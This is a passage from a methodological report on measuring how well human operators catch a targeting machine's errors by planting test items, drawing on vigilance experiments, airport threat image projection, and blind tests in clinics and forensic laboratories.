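The number and timing of artificial signals may matter too. According to Reece, a 1965 study by Budin found that a few dummy signals steadied performance, but many worsened the decline. In a 1968 experiment by Baker and O'Hanlon, some participants had an extra display that occasionally came on, and two real signals always followed within the next 14 items. These participants were more likely to detect the first signal than signals at other times, perhaps because they had learned to treat the display as a warning.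 If plants always arrived at the start of a shift, operators might likewise learn when to look carefully.

Reece's own experiment suggests that a few artificial signals can change behaviour. Thirty students each spent an hour looking at nearly 1,300 horizontal lines and had to report the few that were slightly longer than the rest. One group saw four of these signals every quarter of an hour. Its detection rate dropped significantly, its criterion became stricter and its *d′* stayed about the same. A second group saw the same number of signals, but in the second half hour it also saw eight even longer lines, which it was supposed to ignore. Its criterion held steady from the second quarter of an hour onwards, and its detection rate did not fall significantly. With ten people per group and so few signals, the result is only suggestive. However, the eight extra lines made up just 0.6 percent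 of all items, so even a low insertion rate may change behaviour when real signals are also rare.

A later experiment, a two-hour task with 82 university students, used many more artificial signals, which made up 8 percent of the items while real signals made up 2 percent. Artificial signals identical to the real ones improved detection of the real ones. To students who could not tell them apart, signals were five times as common. Two plants per 100 nominations would likewise make errors seem five times as common to operators whose machine is wrong 0.5 percent of the time.

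### Injected signals and feedback for sonar operators

*Countering loss of vigilance in sonar watchstanding using signal injection* (Mackie, Wylie and Smith, 1994) reports the most relevant military experiments. Sonar operators watch for weak or brief signals that seldom appear, and usually get no feedback on their performance. The researchers injected artificial signals into the task, gave feedback, and measured how long people took to detect a target.

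Detection improved markedly in all four initial experiments, and the benefit generally grew the longer the watch lasted. The higher number of signals alone could not explain the improvement. People became more willing to report targets, but they also detected them more efficiently and spent significantly more time looking at the search display. False alarms rose modestly. Mackie and colleagues judged the increase tolerable because detection was so much faster, and people quickly recognised most of their false alarms and reported them as such. A fifth experiment, with trained sonar operators and prototype displays for an advanced sonar system, confirmed the benefits.

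If operators who confirm nominations responded in the same way, planting false ones could make them better at their job. Operators who only became more willing to reject nominations (a criterion shift) would catch more false ones but also reject more correct ones. Looking at the image for longer might let them catch more errors without rejecting more correct nominations. But the benefits came from injected signals combined with feedback, so they are weaker evidence about a programme that never tells operators the results.

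False alarms may also do more harm in targeting than in sonar. A sonar operator who reports a contact by mistake can keep watching and withdraw the report, but an operator who rejects a correct nomination of a rocket launcher may not get another chance, because the launcher can drive away. Extra time spent on each image is also a problem when many others are waiting.

### Feedback, supervision and expectations

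A programme might avoid changing operators' behaviour by withholding the results from them, but that depends on why feedback works. Airport TIP also gives screeners feedback, and feedback generally improves performance in vigilance experiments. Diaz and Hancock note in *Knowledge of Results (KR) and Vigilance* that the mechanism is still unclear: feedback might give people information about signals, or it might simply motivate them. Withholding the results should prevent most of the effect if feedback works mainly through information, but if motivation matters more, operators might change their behaviour as soon as they hear that the tests exist.

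The Fort Bliss experiments suggest that motivation affects detection. Bergum and Lehr gave one group of trainees feedback on every signal, a second group feedback on half of the signals and a third group none. Groups given more feedback detected more signals, but the differences were not statistically significant. Supervision had a clearer effect. The researchers told 20 trainees that a lieutenant colonel or a master sergeant would drop in from time to time. These trainees detected significantly more signals than an unsupervised group, although each received only about four visits in 135 minutes. The visitors also pointed out missed signals, so the effect did not come only from being watched.

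*Vigilance and Target Detection* cites another study in which a second person's presence improved a monitor's performance only if that person could see how well the monitor was doing. Operators in a declared blind programme, who know that test items exist but not which they are, would be in a similar position. They might check every nomination more carefully because any could be a test.

Bonuses for catching planted targets could make operators worse at detection once the bonuses stop. Bergum and Lehr offered trainees 20 cents for each signal they detected and deducted 20 cents for each one they missed. The trainees did better than an unpaid group only for the first 20 minutes. In a second session without payment, they did worse than people who had never been paid.

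People's expectations about how common signals are can also persist after the signal rate changes. In experiments by Colquhoun and Baddeley that Reece reviews, people first practised with signals in either 18 or 2 percent of items. Those who had practised at the higher rate detected more signals in the next session, whether signals were then common or rare. If operators' expectations persisted in the same way, their catch rate might stay high for some time after planting stopped. Comparing months with and without plants would then understate the effect of planting.

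People do not always notice a change in prevalence, however. Embrey (1976) found that inspectors looking for defects could adjust their criterion to a new defect rate from one session to the next if they received feedback, and within a session if someone warned them beforehand. A few unannounced plants without feedback might therefore leave the criterion unchanged. In *Manipulating the Response Criterion in Visual Monitoring*, 48 people watched a panel for an hour and had to pick out long changes in brightness from short ones. When the ratio of signals to non-signals stayed at one to nine, the share of signals they detected fell over time. Raising the ratio to one to one during the hour led to more detections than keeping it at one to nine, but fewer than starting at one to one.

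### What planting could do to the catch rate

These experiments suggest that planted nominations would make operators reject more nominations, including correct ones. The effect would probably be larger if operators received feedback. This is an inference from other tasks, since no published experiment has tested it on people confirming targets.

The rule for the best threshold predicts a shift in the same direction. Suppose 5 percent of nominations are false, and wrongly accepting one is as bad as wrongly rejecting one. An operator should then reject a nomination only if the evidence is more than 19 times as likely for a false nomination as for a true one. Adding two false plants per 100 nominations lowers this threshold to about 14. If only 0.5 percent of nominations are false, the same number of plants lowers it from 199 to about 40. The rule assumes that operators know the new proportion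 of false nominations and can't tell which ones are planted.

The hypothetical operators catch 80 percent of false nominations and reject 5 percent of correct ones. If planting made them more willing to reject nominations and doubled their false rejection rate to 10 percent, their catch rate would rise to about 89 percent with no change in *d′*. Out of 1,000 real nominations, they would catch about four more errors and reject about 48 more correct nominations.

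The 89 percent figure would be accurate while planting continued, if the plants were as hard to catch as real errors, but it would be wrong for operators who had never seen a plant. A commander who measured one unit and assumed the rest of the force was just as careful would expect 11 percent of false nominations to get through elsewhere, when 20 percent would. Planting permanently across the whole force would avoid this mistake, but it would also make the extra rejections permanent.

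A simulator experiment could test the inference. Trained operators would review archived nominations that investigators had confirmed as true or false, 5 percent of them false. The experimenters would randomly assign the operators to four groups: no planted false nominations, plants without feedback, plants with feedback, and no plants but feedback on some ordinary nominations. They would leave the plants out of the scores and compare how the groups handled the ordinary nominations, including false rejections, deferrals and time per image. A later phase without plants or feedback would show how long any change lasted.

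Detecting a rise in the catch rate from 80 to 89 percent with 80 percent power takes about 250 false nominations per group by the usual formula. If differences between operators account for 5 percent of the variation in results, 40 operators per group would be enough, each reviewing about 180 ordinary nominations over four or five shifts at 40 a shift. An armed force could run such an experiment without putting fictional targets into a live system.

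### Wrong advice in the West Point experiment

Experimenters can also test people on wrong advice outside their normal work, as in the West Point experiment. Participants told friendly aircraft from hostile ones by wing taper, wing-tip shape and tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten more aircraft, with a time limit of seven or ten seconds and part of the aircraft hidden.

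In most rounds, participants then received advice from an AI or a human analyst before giving a final answer. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested or still being tested, and the researchers randomised whether the advice was right. They judged reliance on the AI only in the five easier rounds, because the pictures in some harder rounds did not contain enough information to check the advice.

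The modeled chance of following wrong AI advice was 8.3 percent for cadets (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1 percent) and 18.2 percent for the public (15.0 to 21.3 percent). The cadets' figure is based on few cases, since they switched to a wrong answer only 20 times in total. Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer after advice from a well-tested adviser as from one still in testing, while the public responded to both about equally.

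It is hard to say how much of the gap between the groups reflects military training. The researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI tools had become much more common. The public also had more reason to take advice, because they classified only 52 percent of aircraft correctly in the practice rounds, barely better than guessing between two answers, while the cadets classified 77 percent correctly. The gap remained when Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds are a rough measure of ability.

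The 8.3 percent is probably lower than the cadets' true miss rate, because it counts only people who changed a right answer to a wrong one. The analysis does not appear to count participants who had already made the same mistake as the AI as failures, though an operator who did this when confirming a nomination would still approve a false one. If the cadets' first answers on the easier trials were as accurate as in practice, 23 percent would have been wrong before they saw any advice. Adding the 8 percent who switched would put the share who ended up agreeing with wrong advice at around 31 percent.

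The experiment does not give a false rejection rate either. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets failed to follow correct advice in 44 percent of trials and the public in 45 percent. But only about half of the AI's advice was correct, so these figures probably include many trials in which participants had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch.

Operators in live work could catch more or fewer errors than the participants did. The AI was wrong about half the time, and participants who noticed may have become more suspicious than operators whose machine is wrong once in 20 or 200 cases. But operators may have minutes rather than seconds to decide, and can sometimes ask for another image. The survey took a median of 12 minutes, too short to measure a decline over a long shift or over months of working with the same software. The cadets volunteered for a small amount of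 course credit, and none of their answers could lead to a strike. Kahn and colleagues also point out that a military could instruct personnel through its procedures to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, a risk that an experiment on individuals does not capture.

A better offline test could last for whole shifts, show operators the machine's proposal first, and make errors rare. Its designers would know the right answer to every nomination, so they could measure both the catch rate and the false rejection rate. But operators would still know that no one could die from their decisions, which might make them less careful than usual, and that someone was testing them, which might make them more careful.

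## What airport records show about fictional threats

Airport screeners take their tests during real work. Any gun on the screen could be fictional or real, and the screener must respond to both in the same way. The results come from trained staff on ordinary shifts over months or years, not from volunteers in a 12-minute survey. At some airports, testers have tried to smuggle real weapons past the same staff, which gives an independent measure to compare with the scores.

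### What happens at the X-ray machine

At the European airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners looked at X-ray images for about 20 minutes at a time before moving to another position at the checkpoint. Each logged in with a personal ID, so the software could link every response to one person. The software drew its fictional threats from two libraries of about 1,000 images each, one for each type of X-ray machine. Bombs made up 60 to 65 percent of the images, and the rest were guns, knives and other prohibited items. Every item appeared in four images, taken from different angles.

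The software randomly picks a bag and an image from the library, then projects the image somewhere onto the X-ray image of the bag. Airports typically do this to 1 to 4 percent of bags. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the software immediately shows whether it had inserted one. If it had, the response counts as a hit, and the screener looks at the bag again without the fictional item, since the bag could still contain a real one. If it hadn't, staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosives. A screener who doesn't respond to a fictional item in time gets a message about the miss.

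Buser and colleagues cite a warning that this feedback may lead screeners who only ever see fictional threats to assume a bag is safe once the software reports that it inserted nothing. An operator who confirms targets could make the same mistake. After rejecting a nomination and learning that it was not a test, the operator might conclude that the target must be genuine and reverse the decision. But the message would mean only that nobody had planted the nomination, and the machine could still be wrong.

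### Pasted threats and whole bags

For cabin baggage, the software usually pastes an image of a threat into the image of a passenger's bag. For checked baggage, it can also show a complete pre-recorded image of a bag that isn't there, with or without a threat inside. This works because many checked-baggage screeners sit apart from the passengers and never see the luggage. A cabin screener would notice that the bag on the screen was not the one on the belt.

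With whole-bag images, designers can inspect every image in advance and discard the ones that look wrong. The threat also appears in the same place in the same bag each time, so the image's difficulty stays constant. Because some of the bags are harmless, the software can measure false alarms directly.

Software that pastes threats into X-ray images can count alarms on bags where it inserted nothing, but it can't determine which of those alarms are false. In the cabin study by Hofer and Schwaninger, the rate of such alarms ranged from 0 to 19 percent across screeners. Buser and colleagues point out that many of them concern oversized bottles of liquid or electronics that passengers forgot to take out. Hofer and Schwaninger suggest recording finds of real weapons separately and subtracting them. The wide range suggests that screeners differ in how readily they raise an alarm, which also affects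 their hit rates. In other work on X-ray screening, Hofer and Schwaninger recommend using measures that combine hits and false alarms rather than the hit rate alone.

Confirming operators are more like checked-baggage screeners, since they usually see only what the system shows them, so a programme could plant complete nominations.

### Early trials and early trouble in the United States

The principle behind fictional threats is older than airport security. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace it to suggestions about radar monitoring and industrial inspection that the psychologist Donald Broadbent discussed in 1964. American interest in using it at airports grew out of poor test results. *Aviation Security* (2000), by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, reports that screeners missed 13 percent of the test objects in carry-on bags in 1978 and about 20 percent in tests the GAO described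 in 1987. After the bombing of Pan Am Flight 103, Congress passed a law in 1990 telling the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to improve the human side of screening.

*Test and Evaluation Plan for Screener Proficiency Evaluation and Reporting System (SPEARS)* (Fobes and McAnulty, 1995) describes a plan for an early evaluation at Los Angeles International Airport. Certified screeners would do their normal jobs, some with threat image projection (TIP) and some without, and the researchers would compare how well the two groups detected bombs. Fobes and McAnulty expected that more frequent threats would make screeners more willing to raise the alarm, which would increase false alarms unless screeners also became better at telling threats from harmless objects.

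*Test and Evaluation Plan for Threat Image Projection with the CTX 5000* (Cormier and Fobes, 1996) describes the closest civil parallel to confirming target nominations. The CTX 5000 scanner automatically searched checked bags for explosives. When its software found something suspicious, it outlined the region on the screen, and a person decided whether to clear the bag or declare it suspect. The scanner raised far more alarms than staff could check by hand. The FAA wanted to insert images of whole bags with their alarms, some true and some false, and to let supervisors control the proportion.

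An inserted false alarm works much like a planted false nomination, because in both cases the machine proposes something wrong and the person should reject it. The main difference is that screeners expected to clear bags that set off an alarm, since nearly all the scanner's own alarms were false, while an operator confirming nominations would expect to reject few of them.

Cormier and Fobes planned to compare how often screeners declared a bag suspect after an inserted false alarm and after one of the scanner's own. A difference would suggest that screeners could recognise the inserted images. A targeting programme could copy this check. They also noted that supervisors sometimes helped to resolve an alarm or overruled the screener. Results from live work might therefore not reflect one person's ability, so they planned separate offline tests. Targeting decisions may also involve several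 people, and the group's catch rate would be a poor measure of any one member's ability.

The US Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Report on the Follow-up Audit of Deployment of Explosives Detection Equipment* (1999) describes problems with the early use of Threat Image Projection (TIP) on checked-baggage scanners at each of seven major airports. The FAA had told airlines to turn TIP on but had given them no procedures for running it, and some airlines and screening companies ignored it. According to the FAA, a typical insertion rate was one image per 100 bags, but the auditors found a machine that inserted one every eight bags. At some airports, screeners had gained access to the settings and switched the tests off or changed how often they appeared. The auditors advised the FAA not to rely on any of the data until proper controls had been in place for some time,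 and the FAA agreed.

Some faults were in the software. In a letter about a whistleblower's complaint, the DOT Office of Inspector General (2002) says that early versions projected some images at fixed intervals, so screeners could predict them. Fictional threats also appeared when the machine was empty, and some were larger than the bag. Engineers had largely fixed these faults by 2002.

In targeting, too, the people being tested may have both the motive and the opportunity to interfere with the test. If the planted nominations are predictable in one unit but not in another, comparing the units' catch rates would be misleading.

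### Current rules

Many countries now require threat image projection (TIP). Under European Union rules, screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum must take further training and pass an image test before they return to work. Some airports also reward or penalise screeners according to their scores.

In the United States, Transportation Security Administration (TSA) managers review the results every month. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016) explains that screeners who fall short of a target percentage in a month must attend remedial training. The target is secret. The TSA also runs about 6,500 covert tests a year, in which people carry prohibited items through checkpoints.

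Collecting the results has been harder than generating them. HSToday, a news site, quotes the GAO's finding that airports' reporting on X-ray operators was incomplete in every fiscal year from 2009 to 2014. The causes included incompatible software and the lack of automatic uploading. An armed force with many types of targeting system could easily have the same problems.

### Fictional threats that look wrong

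Random placement produces some odd images. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* began with interviews of nine screeners. Some described threats that seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, or that floated at an angle above a flat laptop. Others mentioned scenes that were technically sound but implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it.

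Fifty-one other screeners then rated 600 images from an international airport, with at least 12 people rating each one. They judged that 24 percent contained an artefact, meaning a visible flaw in how the software had combined the images, that 26 percent showed an unrealistic scenario, and that 34 percent had at least one of these problems. Problems appeared in 65 percent of images where the threat was projected onto loose items in a tray, compared with 8 percent where it was projected onto a bag. A cluttered bag gives the software more places where a threat could plausibly lie.

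These figures may overstate what screeners notice at work. When the researchers first asked a general question, participants rated only 14 percent of the images as artificial. Participants reported more flaws when the researchers then asked about one type of flaw at a time, perhaps because this narrowed their focus. But screeners hardly ever see real bombs and may not know what one should look like. Flaws that nobody consciously notices could also make a threat easier to find.

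The study did not measure how much the flaws raised the hit rate. It also raises the more troubling possibility that screeners might start to look for artefacts instead of weapons. Operators who confirm targets could do the same with planted nominations.

Projecting threats only onto bags would remove most of the unrealistic images, but screeners might then pay less attention to trays. The researchers therefore recommend keeping some threats in trays. A targeting programme would face a similar choice if convincing false targets were easy to make for some kinds of scene and hard for others.

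### How many fictional threats it takes to rank screeners

A score is useful for ranking people only if it is reasonably consistent. Psychologists treat an observed score as the sum of a person's true score and random error. Reliability is the share of the variation between people's scores that comes from true differences:

reliability = true variance / (true variance + error variance).

One way to estimate the reliability of individual scores is to split each person's results in half and correlate the halves across people. Hofer and Schwaninger compared odd days with even days for 333 cabin screeners. The correlation was only 0.19 with one month of data and 0.33 with seven months. Correlations between successive periods of one to three months were somewhat higher, at 0.32 to 0.58, but still too low for judging individuals.

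For 74 checked-baggage screeners, who saw whole-bag images, the correlation between scores on odd and even days was 0.70 after one month and 0.94 after 16 months. Their images were harder than the cabin screeners', and each threat always appeared with the same bag. Nearly all the cabin screeners had scored very high, so there was little difference between them to measure.

Because each half contains only half the data, such correlations understate the reliability of the full set. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this. If a test has reliability *r*₁, a test *k* times as long has reliability

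*r*₂ = *k r*₁ / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*₁].

Doubling the length (*k* = 2) raises the seven-month cabin figure from 0.33 to 0.50, which is still below the 0.7 usually required for a first indication or for comparing groups. Decisions that affect individuals require at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9.

Buser and colleagues had far more data, with 1,199,838 responses to fictional threats by 728 cabin screeners over four years, at an insertion rate of 2.9 percent. They paired each screener's successive results, randomly split each pair between two halves, and correlated the halves across screeners. They repeated this 10,000 times and averaged the results. The Spearman–Brown formula closely predicted how reliability grew with the number of fictional threats, even though every threat appeared in a different bag. They could therefore calculate how many fictional threats each screener needed to see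 for a reliable measurement.

| Reliability | Needed in the first half-year | Screeners who saw too few | Needed in the eighth half-year | Screeners who saw too few |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 16 percent | 189 | 53 percent |
| 0.8 | 159 | 25 percent | 324 | 82 percent |
| 0.9 | 357 | 52 percent | 728 | 100 percent |

By the last half-year of the study, fewer than one in five screeners had seen enough fictional threats to meet the recommended standard for deciding who needs remedial training, partly because more screeners were spending some of their time on other equipment. Monthly decisions are even less reliable. Screeners at this airport saw an average of about 57 fictional threats a month, which by the formula gives a reliability of about 0.6 at the start of the study and 0.4 at the end. If American screeners saw similar numbers and differed from one another by similar amounts,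 many would miss a monthly target and be sent to training because of bad luck.

Ranking operators who confirm nominations would take longer. In the earlier example, an operator who reviews 800 nominations a month sees 16 plants. If operators differed as much as these screeners did, reaching a reliability of 0.7 would take between six months and a year, and reaching 0.9 would take between two and nearly four years.

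### When nearly everyone scores well

The number of fictional threats needed for a given reliability doubled because screeners' hit rates rose. Suppose screeners find 80 percent of fictional threats on average, and their true hit rates have a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. If each screener sees 100 fictional threats, chance adds an error of about 4 points to each measured hit rate. The reliability is then 6² / (6² + 4²), or 0.69.

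Suppose that the average rises to 95 percent. Nobody can score above 100, so screeners bunch together near the top, which is called a ceiling effect. The standard deviation of their true hit rates shrinks to 2 points. The error from chance shrinks too, but only to about 2.2 points, so reliability falls to 0.46. Buser and colleagues found the same pattern in their data. Error decreased over the four years, but true differences between screeners decreased faster.

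The effect probably also explains much of the low reliability in Hofer and Schwaninger's cabin study. Pasting alone does not make the results unusable, since the later study also used pasted threats, and roughly 100 per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7 in periods when the average hit rate was below 90 percent.

Low reliability can be acceptable. If every operator really catches 98 percent of the machine's errors, ranking the operators will be difficult, but a commander has little need to rank them. The estimate of the unit's average catch rate would also be more precise than if operators caught 80 percent. The danger is that everyone may score 98 percent because the planted nominations are too easy to spot.

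#### Did screeners improve or learn the images?

Buser and colleagues could not tell why hit rates rose. Screeners may have improved through experience and training, or the airport may have become better at choosing them. Screeners may also have learned to recognize the fictional threat images in the library, although the airport replaced at least 10 percent of them each year.

By a rough calculation, a screener who stayed for all four years and saw the average number of fictional threats would have seen about 2,760, half of them from each library. Ignoring replacements, the screener would have seen each image only about 1.4 times. But the images in each library showed only about 250 different items, so the screener would have seen each item five or six times, in different bags and from different angles.

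Repetition could be a greater problem with planted nominations than with fictional threats at airports. An operator who sees 16 plants a month from a library of 100 would see each one about twice a year. Airport screeners see the same gun in different bags, but a repeated nomination would show the same building, road and vehicle, so an operator might well remember it.

Buser and colleagues conclude that TIP can compare performance over time. But they are uncertain about the effect of familiarity, which weakens that conclusion because growing recognition of old images could hide a real decline in detection. They advise airports to replace easy images when the average hit rate nears 90 percent. This restores the differences between screeners' scores but makes the test harder, so scores from before and after the change are not comparable. To compare operators with each other and over time, a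 targeting programme could introduce new plants gradually and keep some older ones for comparison, showing each operator only those that he or she had not seen before.

### Tests with real objects

Covert tests show whether people who find fictional threats also find real ones. An early study in Reno, Nevada, in 1998 compared the TIP scores of the five best and five worst scorers with how well they detected physical test objects. The whistleblower said a manager ordered him to leave out a low scorer who had done exceptionally well with the test objects. The DOT Office of Inspector General found no evidence for the accusation but found weaknesses in the method. The screening company had collected the TIP data well before the covert tests. A study of ten people also could not have settled much.

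The FAA took up the question again in *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation of X-ray Threat Image* (Monichetti and Snyder, 2000), which proposed having screeners examine real threats, pasted threats and whole-bag images, and comparing both hits and false alarms. In the letter, the inspector general mentions an FAA evaluation from the same year that supported TIP as an additional measure of screeners' ability, but insists that TIP is no substitute for covert tests with realistic objects.

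The strongest evidence comes from Buser and colleagues, who analysed 1,184 covert tests on about 470 of the screeners they studied. For these tests, the airport recruited people to carry guns, bombs, knives and other prohibited items through its checkpoints in their bags. For each test, the researchers averaged the screener's TIP results from the six months before and the six months after. They estimated how well this average predicted the test's outcome, allowing for the type of item, the checkpoint, the X-ray machine and the difficulty of the test.

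Screeners found 79 percent of the real items. A screener's odds of passing a covert test were 48 percent higher for each standard deviation their TIP hit rate was above average (46 percent by the coefficient in the paper's table of results). Starting from a pass rate of 79 percent, that increase in the odds would raise the pass rate by only about 6 percentage points, to 85 percent. A screener one standard deviation below average would pass about 72 percent of the time and so miss about 28 percent of the items, substantially more than the 15 percent missed by a screener one standard deviation above.

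Earlier results were mixed. Mitroff, Ericson and Sharpe (2018), in *Predicting Airport Screening Officers' Visual Search Competency With a Rapid Assessment*, tested whether a modified mobile app could predict screeners' performance at work. According to Buser and colleagues, Mitroff's team also compared TIP scores with covert tests, found a correlation of 0.31 in one data set and none in another, and concluded that the validity of TIP was unclear.

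A weak correlation can hide a strong relationship, because covert tests are few and noisy. In the study by Buser and colleagues, screeners took an average of two or three each, too few to judge a person's ability. Random error in two measures multiplies the correlation between them by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Suppose true ability on the two tests correlated at 0.8, and TIP had a hypothetical reliability of 0.7 and covert tests 0.2. The expected observed correlation would be 0.8 × √(0.7 × 0.2), or about 0.3. A correlation of 0.31 is therefore compatible with a useful test, and a modest data set could miss the relationship altogether. But the correlation of zero could also mean that TIP worked poorly where those data came from.

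The larger study makes a real connection more likely, at least at one airport, but the reason for it is less certain. Buser and colleagues had no usable data on false alarms, so some of the high scorers may simply have raised the alarm more often. That would help them find both fictional and real threats, but it would also lead to more unnecessary searches.

### Ranking people and counting misses

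The airport data give reasonable support to the claim that screeners who find more fictional threats also find more real ones. But they contradict the claim that a screener who finds 90 percent of fictional threats will find 90 percent of real ones, since screeners did worse with the real items. Buser and colleagues explicitly warn against expecting the two rates to match.

Ranking staff is enough for many purposes at an airport, such as deciding who needs more training, and it would serve the same purposes in a targeting unit. But estimating how many false nominations get through requires the actual catch rate. If operators caught 90 percent of the planted errors but 79 percent of the real ones, about twice as many false nominations would get through as the programme predicted, even if it had ranked every operator correctly.

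The 79 percent figure depends on how the testers hid the items, so it is not the rate at which screeners would stop real attackers. For a gun at the baseline checkpoint, the model's coefficients imply that an average screener would pass about 82 percent of the easiest tests, 61 percent of the middle category and 35 percent of the hardest. The quality-control team reviewed the difficulty ratings after each test, and if they knew the outcome, they may have rated missed items as harder. Even so, concealment seems to matter more than which screener is on duty.

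The American experience was similar. Before 2001, ordinary FAA inspectors had to put their simulated bombs in uncluttered bags, where they would be easy to see. The agency's covert "Red Team" hid its devices among clutter, as a terrorist might, and reported high failure rates throughout its existence.

Airports have to invent their test items because real bombs almost never arrive at a checkpoint. A targeting programme could also use real errors. A targeting machine that is wrong in 5 percent of cases produces plenty of them, and investigators could confirm some and keep the original images. Testers could then show operators both manufactured and archived errors in a simulator and compare how often operators reject each kind. If operators caught 90 percent of the manufactured errors and 79 percent of the archived ones, testers would know roughly how much the manufactured errors overstate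 operators' ability to catch real ones. They would need to repeat the comparison whenever the software or the library changed. The archive would also tend to contain errors that somebody had already caught, so the true gap could be wider.

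## Unannounced test cases in hospitals and forensic laboratories

Hospitals can sometimes discover errors that nobody noticed at the time, because a cancer that a radiologist misses is often found a year or two later. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, used such cases, among others, to test breast screening at a large academic hospital. They disguised 100 old mammograms as those of new patients and added them to the clinic's regular workload. The radiologists had agreed to take part, but they didn't know which patients were fictional.

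### Fictional patients in a breast clinic

Fifty of the 100 mammograms showed a cancer. The original reader had found the cancer in some of these and had called others normal, although the cancer was visible in hindsight. The other 50 mammograms came from women who showed no sign of cancer for at least two years afterwards. The researchers gave each case a fictitious name, identification number and date of birth, along with a suitable history and records, and kept only the true year of birth.

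Over nine months, the researchers inserted the cases into the batches of mammograms that radiologists read hours or days after the women's appointments. Each case appeared once, and any of the 14 radiologists might read it. A radiologist who tried to file a final abnormal report learned that the case was a test, and the researchers blocked all 100 cases from official reporting. No radiologist reported recognising an inserted case.

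The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers, or 30 percent. Nine months after this phase ended, six of them read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session of about three hours, knowing that it was a study, and missed 12 percent of the cancers on average. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one found each of the other eight, so most of the missed tumours were visible. False alarms on the normal mammograms were less common in the clinic (20 percent) than in the laboratory (27 percent), but that difference could be due to chance.

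The 30 percent figure is imprecise because it is based on only 50 cancers, and its exact 95 percent interval runs from 18 to 45 percent. But the gap between the two settings is too large to be due to chance. If confirming operators behaved the same way, a commander who relied on an announced exercise would expect 12 percent of false nominations to get through when the real figure was 30 percent.

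### Rarity or awareness?

In the laboratory session, half of the cases had cancer, compared with about 1 percent in the clinic (up from a normal 0.3 percent). The laboratory readers also knew that their readings would not affect any patient's care.

Evans and colleagues think rarity is the likelier cause. They argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real, and that more misses and fewer false alarms are the usual pattern when targets are rare. Signal detection calculations partly support this explanation. The radiologists' criterion was about 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the laboratory, so they were less willing to call a mammogram abnormal in the clinic. However, their sensitivity, *d′*, also seems to have been lower in the clinic, at about 1.4 compared with 1.8. This difference may be due to chance, because there were so few cases. If it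 is real, something besides rarity probably contributed, since rarity mostly shifts the criterion.

The experiment that would settle the matter was impractical. Radiologists would have noticed if the share of cancers in the clinic had been raised even to 10 percent, and a laboratory session with 1 percent would have needed thousands of normal mammograms. Targeting may be easier to study, because machine errors could be much more common than cancers. If 5 percent of nominations are false, an announced session with 1,000 archived nominations would contain 50 errors at the normal rate, and a unit of 20 operators could review all 1,000 in little more than a shift. The same 50 errors could be planted, a few at a time, in a simulated or live queue for other operators. Any difference in the catch rate would then reflect awareness of the test more than the rarity of errors.

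The radiologists in the clinic also had some idea that they were being tested. All had signed consent forms, and at the study's error rates about 45 of the 100 readings would have ended with a notice that the case was a test, or roughly three per radiologist. Knowing that some cases were tests evidently did not make them as accurate in the clinic as they later were in the laboratory.

The notices went mostly to people who had found a cancer, while those who missed one heard nothing. In targeting, the operators who fail would be the most likely to find out they had been tested, because the interlock has to act when an operator approves a planted false nomination.

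### Why laboratories do better on announced tests

Clinical laboratories provide evidence on the effect of knowing about a test that is less affected by rarity. The US Centers for Disease Control sent laboratories some samples openly as tests and others disguised as patients' specimens, with false paperwork. Most laboratories scored perfectly on the open tests, but the same laboratories scored at least 27 percentage points lower on the blind ones. Boone, Hansen and colleagues (1982), in *Laboratory evaluation and assistance efforts*, found that laboratories gave the open samples to their most experienced staff, analysed them several times or sent them to another laboratory.

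*A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process*, a 2025 paper on veterinary laboratories, describes how laboratories treat test samples differently from real ones. A laboratory may analyse a test sample several times and report the average, when it would analyse a real sample only once. This hides the variation in its everyday results. Anecdotally, some laboratories also stop other work and recalibrate their instruments when a test arrives. A targeting unit that expected an exercise could likewise put its best analyst on the queue and have a colleague check each decision.

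A comparison of forensic laboratories in 1977 found that both false positives and false negatives were more frequent with blind samples, which the laboratories did not know were tests. A change in the threshold for reporting a positive would not by itself increase both. The laboratories did worse, or at least less careful, work when they thought the sample was routine.

The US military has run blind tests in its drug-testing laboratories since the 1980s, placing disguised samples among the specimens from service members. A chemist who helped set up the Navy's programme told the Los Angeles Times in 1986 that more than 4,000 blind tests over four years had produced no false positives and a small percentage of false negatives. The services have published little of the data, so outsiders can't check how realistic the samples were.

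### How Houston builds a mock case

The Houston Forensic Science Center, which examines evidence mainly for the city's police, has run a more open programme since 2015. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the centre's Quality Division, which is separate from the testing sections, makes up cases and submits them for testing.

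Staff obtain a genuine police case number, take a name from a fake-name website and pick an address from an online map. For a drink-driving case, they pack tubes of blood with a known alcohol concentration into the kit that officers use and fill in the form by hand. For a fingerprint case, a volunteer handles a tool, a drinks can or a phone. The item goes to the police property room, receives the usual barcode and returns to the laboratory by the same route as real evidence.

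Requests for analysis normally come from a police officer, so several officers have let the Quality Division use their names on test cases. The division tells an officer each time it uses their name, because an analyst who called with a question would otherwise hear that the officer knew nothing about the case. Operators who ask another unit about a planted nomination could expose it in the same way.

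The laboratory also has to keep its fake cases out of real criminal records. It enters volunteers' fingerprints into the local database under false names and presents the fake cases only as property or other non-violent crimes. Examiners search prints from such crimes only in the local database, so the prints don't reach state or federal databases.

By 2018 the Houston Forensic Science Center was aiming for mock cases equal to 5 percent of each section's monthly output, which meant 30 drug cases a month but only one firearms case. According to its *Quality Manual* (2025), the programme is still in force, and the mock cases do not replace the announced tests the laboratory needs for accreditation.

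### What counts as a satisfactory result

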